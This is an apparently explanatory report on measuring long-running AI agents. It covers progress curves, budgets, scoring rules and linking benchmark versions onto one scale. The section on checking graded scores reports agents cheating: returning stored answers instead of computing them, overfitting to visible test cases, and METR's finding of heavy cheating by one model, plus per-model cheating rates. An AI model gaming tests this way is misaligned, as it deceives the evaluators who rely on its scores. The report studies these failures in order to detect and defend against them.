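If progress within a run followed a known curve, testers could predict the results of long runs from short ones. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, July 2026) looks for such a curve in about 38,000 hours of agent interaction. Its 134 tasks include scientific data analysis, software, formal proofs and games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and can submit repeatedly to a hidden grader that returns feedback. In the main experiment, five models each attempted every task three times.

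Progress on a single task is irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. But the best score so far, averaged over all the tasks, closely follows a *log-sigmoid* curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here t is the time the agent has worked, S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that score, and β is its steepness. With a ceiling of 55 points, a midpoint of 50 minutes and a β of 1, the curve gives 38.8 points after two hours, 45.5 after four and 51.4 after twelve. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 39.0, 45.7 and 51.3 at those times. On this curve, another 12 hours would add less than two points.

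ByteDance Seed's explanation treats a task as a network of small pieces of work, each worth some of the score. Finished pieces help the agent complete related ones. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned. Progress requires finished pieces to build on and unfinished ones to work on, so its rate is proportional to x(1 − x). The explanation also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do, so the natural scale for time is logarithmic:

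dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x).

Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid. The derivation assumes that finished work helps about equally across the network. A bottleneck that blocks everything after it would break this assumption.

Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well as the log-sigmoid, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with its 0.390, so the data don't single out this mechanism. A straight line in log time did clearly worse, with an error of 0.717. The good fit (R² of at least 0.997) is also less surprising than it sounds, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps.

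The forecasting test is stronger evidence. ByteDance Seed fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the 12-hour run. The typical error was below one point for all five models. The test is useful but not a demanding one, since the models' scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. The test also covers only later hours of the same runs, so it doesn't show that the curve would predict results for a new model or new tasks.

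ByteDance Seed also reports that learning speed, measured as the points gained in two hours, doubles about every three months. It used 18 tasks, chosen because the models' first attempts scored about the same. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from the previous September. However, first attempts averaged about 7 points out of 100, so the doubling must stop before gains exceed about 93 points.

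Of these results, only the forecast from the first 6.5 hours was checked against held-out data. The full 12-hour curves, the three-month doubling time and AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens are fits to the data. OWE-Bench's scores at shorter limits are direct measurements, while FrontierCS 2's cost curves come from applying a fitted model to re-scored runs.

### Choosing a budget

Limits on tokens, money and time each suit a different purpose. A token limit isn't affected by changes in price or server speed, so it is the best choice for comparisons over several years. But a token from one model can cost far more than a token from another. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra used 89 million tokens per attempt and cost $235, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 211 million and cost $105.

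A money limit is closer to a buyer's decision, but it goes out of date when prices change. It should also cover the cost of experiments and hardware, though OWE-Bench's figures leave out the GPUs that seven of its tasks use. A time limit resembles a deadline at work, but it also rewards agents that keep working while jobs run in the background, which the GPT models do more often than the Claude models. Whichever limit designers choose, they should tell the agent what it is and report the other two quantities with the results.

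AISI and the security company Irregular propose choosing the limit by looking at *cost per success*, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, and rises again at large ones because runs that will never succeed continue for longer. Suppose that 100 runs cost $200 at a low limit and 20 succeed, while at a high limit they cost $800 and 40 succeed. The cost per success is $10 at the low limit and $20 at the high one, but the low limit misses half the successes.

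Cost per success is a good measure for someone buying work from an agent, but a poor one for a safety tester who needs to know what the agent can do. The tester should raise the token limit until the score stops improving. In AISI's tests, about 8% of the tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens, and a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

The designer must also decide whether agents may divide the budget among several attempts. Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with the better of two half-length runs, chosen by their scores on the practice cases. The single run scored 5.7 points higher on average over five tasks. *EdgeBench* reports a similar result for Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, where one 12-hour run scored 43.0 and the best of six two-hour runs scored 36.1.

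Comparisons between agents and people also need matching budgets. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr notes that the best agent on PaperBench scored about half as high as people did, but the people had four times as long.

### Keeping cost on its own axis

No single budget suits every reader, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the score as a function of compute. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* also argues for such curves. A designer can get most of a curve with little extra compute by saving results throughout long runs, then repeat a few runs with shorter stated limits to see whether the agents adjust their pace to the limit.

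Combining score and cost into one number requires deciding how much a point is worth. These are three models' results for full-length runs on OWE-Bench.

| Model | Score | Cost per attempt | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.4% | $1.37 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.0% | $38.65 | 1.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | $105.08 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek earns by far the most points per dollar, although it scores less than a quarter as much as Fable. It is the best choice for a buyer who values each extra point at less than $1.40. Sonnet is the best choice at $1.40 to $4.26 per point, and Fable is above that. Readers can't make this choice for themselves if a benchmark publishes only points per dollar. If it shows score and cost on separate axes, they can apply their own value per point, and a fall in prices doesn't look like an improvement in the quality of the work.

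Separate axes also let researchers compare agents with people on cost. METR (2026) proposes an *expenditure horizon*, the budget above which people are more cost-effective than agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent may find the first improvements for much less and then run out of ideas, so beyond some budget people achieve more for the same money. If the agent does better at every budget, the expenditure horizon is infinite.

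## Checking that a graded score was earned

A graded score can be too high even when the formula, the budget and the number of runs are sound. Agents can earn credit for unusable work, for solutions that succeed only on the cases they could see, or for exploiting the measurement. If a model judges the work, its mistakes add to the error.

### Code that passes its tests but can't be merged

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a review of the whole result. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, whose own developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve each one. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests, and 38% of its runs passed all of them. METR's staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 issues. Four of the 15 runs had passed the tests, but none produced code that the project could accept without substantial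 further work.

| Problem | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests covered only the first problem. The other problems were about as common in runs that passed as in runs that failed, though only four runs passed.

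METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a run that passed the tests and 42 minutes to fix an average run, which implies about 48 minutes for one that failed. Passing the tests saved some work but left about a third of the original job to do. These are rough estimates, and both projects have unusually high standards.

In March, METR (2026) repeated the comparison with four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 patches by five models for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

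METR also tried a lower bar, counting patches that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half of their test scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

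A benchmark can detect this problem by having experts review a random sample of the agents' passing results, mixed with human work of known quality. If the experts accept a far smaller share of the agents' results than of the human work, the tests are missing something important.

### One fatal error among many satisfied checks

Partial credit can hide a fatal error even when the checks cover it. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) had a language model write a checklist for each task from its instructions and official tests. A second model then marked each item using the run's log. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to publish a software package on a server. One run scored 67% by satisfying four of six items, because the package had the right name, version and function. But the agent never started the server, so nobody could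 have downloaded the package.

Qin and colleagues therefore also report a *zero-violation score*, which is 1 if the judge finds no violated items and 0 otherwise. The run above scores 0. Giving the essential item a larger weight would have lowered the run's partial score, but not to zero.

The zero-violation score misses any error that the judge misses. In a spreadsheet task, three runs satisfied three, five and all nine of the nine items, but all three failed the official tests. The third run's log supported every item and its zero-violation score was 1, but the file it saved was wrong. When Qin and colleagues added the official result as a tenth item, the third run's partial score was still 90%. The zero-violation score agreed with the official result in only 66% of 4,455 runs. It is useful alongside a test of the final product but can't replace one.

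### Visible cases and hidden cases

An agent can also fit its solution to the examples it has. In OWE-Bench, the set of long engineering tasks, agents receive practice cases and the verifier scores their work on hidden ones. Cole and colleagues scored the same solutions on both for 21 of the 26 tasks, and scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases. In one task, the agent writes programs that rebuild machine parts from drawings. Gemini 4 Argon's best attempt reproduced two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two similar hidden parts. In software engineering, one attempt in seven passed every check on the practice cases and scored zero on the hidden ones.

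When Cole and colleagues showed each model the log of its own run and asked it to forecast its hidden score, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. The researchers also gave agents another hour to work on some finished solutions and told them to validate every change on the practice cases. These agents became more cautious about changing their solutions but scored no better than agents without this instruction.

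A lower score on the hidden cases doesn't prove that an agent fitted its work to the practice cases, since the hidden cases may be harder. In two of the tasks, the hidden cases come from different machines or regions by design, and the average gap falls to 12 points when those tasks are excluded. A gap much larger than other agents' on the same tasks is better evidence. Argon's gap was 35 points, while the other 13 models' gaps ranged from 10 to 22. Scoring on the practice cases would have moved Argon from eighth place to fifth but changed the overall ranking little (a rank correlation of 0.96).

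A benchmark should keep its final test cases hidden and also score each solution on the visible ones, so that readers can see the difference between the two scores.

### Exploits in the measurement

Agents can gain more from cheating when the scoring rewards results better than the reference. Suppose a task has a baseline speed of 1× and a reference speed of 4×. In 96 of 100 runs, the agent honestly matches the reference. In the other four, its program returns a stored answer instead of computing one, and appears to run at 10,000×.

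| Scoring rule | Honest run | Cheating run | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Log-ratio clipped at 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Log-ratio | 1 | 6.6 | 1.23 |
| Linear | 1 | 3,333 | 134 |

The clip limits how much cheating can raise a score, but it also makes cheating harder to detect, because a legitimate 64× run also scores 3. The benchmark should therefore keep the raw measurements. In their Terminal-Bench re-run, Dong and colleagues found two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex that had passed by cheating. The pass/fail verdicts looked normal, but the quantity recorded for each run was unusual.

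An unusual measurement is a reason to read the log, but it doesn't prove cheating. On another task in the same experiment, Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9×, compared with 1.3× for the two models it tied with on passes, and Dong and colleagues treated those runs as genuine. A result that exceeds a physical limit is much stronger evidence of cheating.

Some exploits produce ordinary scores, so reviewers can't rely on outliers alone. In OWE-Bench, a few programs returned stored example shapes instead of reconstructing new ones, and none of them scored above 21%. Cole and colleagues found these programs by having language models read the logs of all 2,912 runs and having people check every case that counted as an exploit. They identified exploit attempts in 38 runs (1.3%). Eight of those runs had earned a reward, which the researchers set to zero. This lowered each model's average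 by at most 0.13 points and changed no ranks.

The attempts achieved little, partly because the verifier runs separately from the agent and uses its own copy of the checking code. Before accepting a task, Cole and colleagues had also told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering work, sometimes with access to the verifier's code. These trials can expose weaknesses before they affect published scores.

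METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then several people review the flagged runs and decide how to re-score them (METR's time-horizon page). The re-scoring decision can matter more than any other part of the analysis. In June 2026, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the model's 50% time horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the higher figure is far outside the range where METR considers its test reliable.

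Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's normal practice, is the best choice for a headline score because the agent didn't do the work. It may underestimate the agent, which might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Excluding runs with cheating discards data from some of the most informative tasks, so it isn't neutral. When the score depends this much on how cheating is treated, readers need to see it under each treatment.

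Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If nobody reviews the runs for cheating, a comparison between models at opposite ends of this range could mainly reflect how often each one cheats. But the rates depend on the tasks and on what counts as cheating, so they don't carry over to other benchmarks. Reviews also miss cases, so AISI, which uses a language model to look for actions outside the permitted scope, treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds.

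### Mistakes by model judges

Many tasks have no quantity to measure, so a language model has to judge the result. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026) tested agents on 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each task has about four criteria, and Gemini 3 Flash judges each criterion separately. It rejected 4 of the 212 criteria that experts judged satisfied (1.9%) and accepted 7 of the 535 that they judged unsatisfied (1.3%).

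How much these errors matter depends on the scoring rule. If an agent satisfies 40% of all criteria, the two kinds of error almost cancel, and its expected average is still 40%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single wrong rejection fails a perfect run. If errors are independent, a perfect run has a 93% chance of passing with four criteria, but only 32% with 60, the average number in the legal benchmark HarveyAI-Lab. The loss may be smaller on clear answers, since the judge made no mistakes on the experts' own solutions.

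Gemini 3 Flash judges the benchmark and also leads it, one point ahead of GPT-5.2. Vidgen and colleagues found one wrong acceptance among 84 verdicts it gave on its own work, a rate similar to the one for other agents' work. A sample this small can't rule out a bias large enough to explain a one-point lead.

Long logs are harder to judge than short answers. Qin and colleagues took 218 items that their judge had marked as satisfied and replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value. The judge still accepted 22% of the altered items. It was consistent when it scored the same runs three times (an agreement of 0.905, where 1 is perfect), but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.615 with those of another model.

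The log may also lack the evidence needed to judge a run. People who saw only the logs gave runs that had passed the official tests an average of 8.9 out of 10, and runs that had failed 7.9. A judge should therefore inspect the final product where possible, and should be able to abstain. On SWE-bench Verified, Qin and colleagues' judge abstained on 42% of items. Counting every abstention as a failure would treat missing evidence as evidence of bad work, even though it would make scores look more decisive.

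The criteria can be wrong too. Experts who hadn't helped to write or review the APEX-Agents tasks attempted 96 of them from scratch. Their attempts revealed minor problems with the instructions, criteria or task information in 10% of the tasks, which Vidgen and colleagues then corrected.

OWE-Bench uses no model judges. Dong and colleagues also recommend using models only to help write the verifiers, so that no agent can persuade a judge during scoring. Scoring without a judge is possible for a program's speed or a building's cost, but most legal memos need a human or model judge.

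### A gate before the grade

The main protection against these errors is a *gate*, a strict pass/fail check that a run must pass before it can earn a graded score. In OWE-Bench's concrete-building task, a design must pass the structural checks before its cost counts. In a graphics task, the program earns credit for efficiency only if it produces exactly the same images as before. The gate should use hidden cases and cover every requirement that would make the result unusable if it were not met. Reviewers can then give a zero to any run that passed the gate by cheating.

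Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the share of runs that pass the gate first and the average graded score second. The average over all runs is

average score = (share that pass the gate) × (average score of those that pass).

Suppose 90% of agent X's runs pass, and those runs score 0.8 on average, while 60% of agent Y's runs pass, and those score 1.2 on average. If failed runs count as 0, both agents average 0.72 overall. That average doesn't show that X is the better choice for someone who needs a valid result every time, and Y for someone who can repeat failed runs and wants the best result.

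The average score of passing runs can also mislead when used alone, because an agent that passes only the easy tasks may have a higher average than one that also passes hard ones. In the Terminal-Bench re-run, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes but differed in graded score. The difference was no longer significant when Dong and colleagues compared only the passing runs.

A strict gate has a serious drawback on hard tasks, where it brings back the floor effect. On DeepRed, the set of hacking challenges, requiring the final flag would have hidden the progress the checkpoints recorded.

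Checks also reject some good work. OpenAI warns that tests from real software projects can be too strict, because developers write them to check one specific change and not every valid solution. Human reviewers can also be too strict. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

On hard tasks, a benchmark can keep the gate and publish partial credit for rejected runs as a separate measure of progress. Adding that credit to the main score would defeat the gate's purpose. The gate should cover only essential requirements, since each unnecessary check could reject good work.

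### The case for all-or-nothing scoring

Vidgen and colleagues go further and give no credit for incomplete work in their main score. Their criteria cover only what a task must include to be complete, so a run that misses any of them is incomplete. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from two files, and a wrong ratio is useless to a client even if the agent used the right files. The score is also easy to interpret, because it is the chance that an agent completes a randomly chosen task in one attempt.

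The table compares this score with the average share of criteria satisfied. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives that average for failed runs.

| Model | All criteria met | Average share of criteria met | Average share in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 39.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 38.7% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.8% | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 30.3% | 18% |
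| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 11.5% | 8% |

Reading 39.5% as a success rate would greatly overestimate Gemini 3 Flash. Most of its failures weren't close to passing. Tasks have about four criteria each, so 20% is less than one criterion. In the research tasks of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, failed runs passed more than half of their tests. The two measures rank all eight models in the same order, so here the choice of measure affects what the score means more than which model ranks first.

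One can reply to Vidgen and colleagues that partial credit measures progress, not usefulness. An agent that satisfies three criteria instead of one has improved, even if a client could use neither result. Vidgen and colleagues partly agree. They also report the average share of criteria met, which they consider potentially more informative for training because it rewards partial progress.

Incomplete work can also be useful to someone able to finish it. METR estimated that fixing code that had passed its tests would take 26 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for the original work, so a developer could save time even though none of the code was ready to merge. But this depends on the developer finding the faults. A client who doesn't notice a wrong number in a financial report may be worse off than with no report.

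All-or-nothing scoring is the better main measure for work that people will use without checking thoroughly, provided the criteria really are essential and the judge is accurate. Partial credit is better for tracking agents that can't yet finish the tasks. For work that a person will correct, the time needed to correct it would be more informative than either score, but measuring it takes considerable effort.

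### Questions to ask about a published score

- What share of runs met every essential requirement? A high average doesn't answer this.
- Did the final score come from cases that the agent couldn't see or query? If so, how much lower was it than the score on the visible cases?
- Did anyone review the runs for cheating, how many cases did they find, and how did they score them?
- Are the raw measurements available, and are any of them far above the rest or beyond a known limit?
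- If a model judged the work, how often did it disagree with experts on similar tasks, and did it see the final product or only a log?
- Did people who hadn't written the tasks try them and check the scoring?
- Would an expert accept a random sample of the passing results?
- If most agents score zero, is there a separate measure of how far they got?

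## Keeping one scale when a benchmark is extended or replaced

When a benchmark no longer separates the best agents, its developers usually publish a harder version and laboratories start reporting results on that instead, so new results cannot be compared directly with old ones. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents laboratories publish with a new model, for flagship models that seven laboratories released between 2024 and 2026. Only a third of a card's agent results were comparable with those of the same laboratory's previous flagship, meaning that they used the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and scaffold. Saturation is only one reason for switching, as laboratories also drop a benchmark when its answers may have leaked into training data.

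Raw scores from different versions of a benchmark can't be compared directly. The Terminal-Bench team reports that Claude Fable 5 passes 83.8% of runs on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. If one agent has been scored only on 2.1 and another only on 3.0, a reader can't tell which is better without knowing how much harder the 3.0 tasks are. Exam boards face the same problem when students take different versions of an exam, and they solve it by *linking* the versions to one scale.

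### Why two versions need something in common

In the Rasch model from the first section, an agent's chance of passing a task depends only on the difference between its ability θ and the task's difficulty β. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. If a tester fits the model to the old and new versions of a benchmark separately, the two fits will have different zero points, and ability estimates from one can't be compared with those from the other.

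Rearranging the model's formula shows how to align them:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β.

The left side is the *log-odds* of passing. If one agent attempts both versions, its ability cancels when the tester subtracts one result from the other:

(θ − β_old) − (θ − β_new) = β_new − β_old.

Running the same agent on both versions of a benchmark shows how much harder the new tasks are. If some tasks appear in both versions, their difficulty cancels when the results of old and new agents are compared, so the difference shows how much stronger the new agents are.

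The two-parameter model, which gives each task its own steepness, has an arbitrary unit as well as an arbitrary zero, so linking two separate fits requires at least two shared agents of different ability.

Models are convenient for linking versions of a benchmark because, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, they can attempt every task, whereas few human examinees could take every test.

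### A link through three agents

Suppose that each version has 100 tasks, all equally hard within that version, and that agents A, B and C attempt both.

| Agent | Old version | New version | Log-odds, old | Log-odds, new | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 14% | 0.41 | −1.82 | 2.22 |
| B | 75% | 27% | 1.10 | −0.99 | 2.09 |
| C | 90% | 48% | 2.20 | −0.08 | 2.28 |

The average difference is 2.20, so the new tasks are about 2.2 logits harder. Agent D, a new model, attempts only the new version and passes 60% of its tasks, which is 0.41 in log-odds. Its ability relative to the old tasks is 0.41 + 2.20, or about 2.6 logits, so it should pass about 93% of them. Agent E, a model its developer has since withdrawn, passed 50% of the old tasks and should pass about 10% of the new ones. D and E never attempted the same task, but the link shows that D is about 2.6 logits stronger.

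The standard error of the link is about 0.2 logits with three agents and would be 0.39 with C alone. Agents that fail nearly all the new tasks provide an imprecise link. If an agent passes 2% of 100 tasks, the standard error of its log-odds is 0.71, compared with 0.20 for an agent that passes half. The shared agents should therefore include the strongest ones available. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same problem with a calibrated set of questions, where ability estimates become imprecise for models outside the range of the reference models. Its method generates new questions that such a model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly and places them on the existing scale.

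Real versions contain tasks of mixed difficulty, which makes a conversion based on total scores unreliable. For example, the same calculation applied to Terminal-Bench's published scores gives a difference between versions 2.1 and 3.0 of 2.3 logits for Fable 5 and 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Luna. GLM 5.2 passed 5.1% of tasks on version 3.0, which converts to 35% on version 2.1 using Fable 5 as the link and 50% using Luna. It is better to fit the model to the results of every task in both versions at once, so that each task gets its own difficulty estimate.

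Dong and colleagues tested linking on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, by treating one half as the old version and a harder half as the new one. Linking the halves by re-running only three reference agents came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy of re-running every old model. This was a favourable case because both halves contain the same kind of contest and score. A new version that adds other kinds of work could be harder to link.

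### Freezing the anchors of a graded score

A graded score already has a scale, which runs from the baseline to the reference solution, but that scale changes if either of them changes. If a benchmark continually updates its reference to the best known result, an agent's score falls whenever another agent sets a record.

Dong and colleagues recommend freezing both anchors and publishing their date. When the reference becomes too weak, the designer can issue a new set of anchors with a new date and convert the old scores. For an unclipped log-ratio, the conversion on each task is

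new score = old score × log(J_old ref / J_base) / log(J_new ref / J_base).

When a 16× reference replaces a 4× one, as in the earlier example, old scores on that task halve, except for clipped scores, which can't be converted without the original measurements. Pass/fail scores always have this problem, because a pass at 4× doesn't show whether the run would also have passed at 16×.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

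Linking can also put many different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this for models and benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models of intermediate ability link the easier benchmarks to the harder ones, so no single model needs an informative score on both the easiest and the hardest.

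The formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is a two-parameter item response model with a whole benchmark in place of a task and an average score in place of a pass rate. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks are spread in difficulty, so a long difficulty ladder produces a shallow slope.

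Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α by minimising the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses a Bayesian fit and gives each model a 90% interval. This version includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, and it uses no information about release dates or computing power. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale's zero and unit.

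A single index value therefore has no meaning on its own, and the effect of a ten-point lead depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A ten-point lead multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index launched, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

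The FAQ also explains why a model's index can change without new results for that model. Epoch fits all the data together, so adding a model or benchmark can slightly shift every other estimate. Anyone comparing two published values should take them from the same fit.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) reduces this problem by giving less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions closely resemble those of many others. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. These benchmarks are at the top of the scale, where benchmark designers most need accurate estimates.

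### Indexes built from individual tasks

Three related indexes use more detailed results than benchmark averages.

| Index | Results it uses | What defines the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Average score on each benchmark | Two models, set at 130 and 150 |
| Messier | Pass or fail on each task | Logits |
| BRIDGE | Pass or fail on each task | Human working time |
| FrontierCS 2 | Passes on each metric and the final score | One model set at 0, with ten points per logit |

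Krsteski and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to the public results in Messier, their collection of 30 agent benchmarks. For each model on each benchmark, they kept the scaffold with the highest success rate. Across 74 models, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. The correlations were similar for programming (0.85) and mathematics (0.84). Adding a slope for each task hardly changed the ranking, so the simpler Rasch model was enough here. The two rankings aren't fully independent, because both indexes include some of the same benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified. The results for individual tasks are public, so anyone can check the Messier index or divide it by type of work.

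Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, express difficulty in human time. They fitted a two-parameter model to METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, then related the difficulty of METR's tasks to their human times:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + constant.

The line explained 81% of the variation in log time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task about 2.26 times as long. The line can also be used to estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed. On Cybench, the set of security contests, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded first-solve time. That test excluded tasks that no model had solved, because their difficulty can't be estimated reliably. The method can therefore reduce the number of human trials for tasks that agents can solve, but it can't measure the hardest tasks on a new ladder until an agent solves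 them. It also assumes a linear relationship between difficulty and log time, although Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

*BRIDGE* also shows how an index can use a graded result. It splits each MLE-bench contest into three rungs of a difficulty ladder, each scored pass/fail: making a valid submission, beating the median entrant and winning a medal.

Mang and colleagues go further in FrontierCS 2, where each task asks an agent to improve on published research code. Their index uses both the set of metrics on which a run beats the reference and the *margin*, the difference between the run's final score and the reference's. They divide the margin by the typical spread of scores on the task to make tasks comparable. If neither of two agents beats the reference on any metric, the margin still shows how much closer one came.

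Both results come from the same run, so treating them as independent would count the same evidence twice. Mang and colleagues therefore add a *run effect*, which lets an unusually good run raise both. They also merge metrics that every run of a task passes or misses together. A failed run can have a higher final score than the reference. In that case, the fit uses only the fact that the run's margin is zero or more, so the run can't get extra credit for a high score on one metric.

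The index ranks agents almost exactly as the pass rate does, and its intervals separate only agents that are far apart. One reason is that a single run's margin has noise of 2.3 units, while being one logit stronger raises an agent's expected margin by only 0.6 units. The margins are more useful for tasks that no agent has passed, since they give some evidence of how close agents are to passing.

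### What one scale assumes

All these indexes summarise an agent's ability in one number. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that even in the two-parameter model, a more able agent has a better chance on every task. The paper's alternative also places language models and tasks in a shared space, so that a language model can do unusually well on the tasks near it.

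Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tested whether a single number can summarize a model's capability, using the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which represented paid professional work. One component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, and the professional benchmarks didn't form a separate factor. But when Zhu hid one of these benchmarks at a time, three factors usually predicted its scores from the other eleven better than one factor did. The improvement was small (squared error fell by 0.037, with scores scaled to a variance of 1), and it reversed when Zhu used tree-based prediction methods.

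Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. A single number is therefore useful for showing that this year's models are better than last year's, partly because new models tend to improve at everything, but it is less informative about models released at the same time. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Even the top-ranked model can depend on the index. *BRIDGE* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first while Epoch ranked Gemini 3 Pro first.

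Specialisation can also distort a link. If a new version has more image tasks and all the linking agents are weak at those, the new version will look harder than it is for other agents. Linking agents should therefore come from several developers.

The linking agents also have to behave as they did before. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and a new scaffold, a larger budget or a switch of evaluation software like METR's can change an agent's results. An agent may also have been trained on the old tasks. Suppose agent C in the example had memorised some old answers and passed only 30% of the new tasks. Its difference would be 3.04 logits, the average would rise to 2.45, and D would appear about 0.26 logits stronger than it is. A tester could detect the problem because the other two agents' differences are close to 2.2, but not if C were the only link. Open-weight models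 make good links because a tester can store the exact model and scaffold and run them again years later.

### Adding harder tasks or refining old ones

Terminal-Bench's developers chose to add harder tasks. *Frontier-Bench* (Bharadwaj, Romero Calvo and colleagues, 2026) announced the new set under that name in July 2026. It was renamed Terminal-Bench 3.0 after a community vote, according to Revelo's *Frontier-Bench is now Terminal Bench 3.0*. The first release had 74 tasks, and the best agent passed 34.4% of them. The gap between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 on the new set. Grok 4.5 had been slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 but fell 3.3 points behind it. The new set covers more kinds of work, so these changes may reflect what the tasks test as well as how hard they are.

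In version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because they were saturated. The team removes a task for saturation only if every model in the latest generation of every model family passes it five times out of five. Removing two tasks that every agent passes would lower a score of 34.4% on 74 tasks to 32.6% on 72. Keeping a few easy tasks in both versions to link their scales would make it easier to place weaker and older agents on the new scale.

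The version number now shows which old results remain usable. A change in the first part, such as from 3.0 to 4.0, means that the tasks or the agents' resources have changed, so agents must run the tasks again. A change in the second part means that only the verifiers have changed, so testers can regrade the saved output. They can do this because the benchmark saves each run's output and grades it in a separate container. A change in the third part leaves old results valid. Linking agents are needed only after a change in the first part, and only for agents that nobody re-runs.

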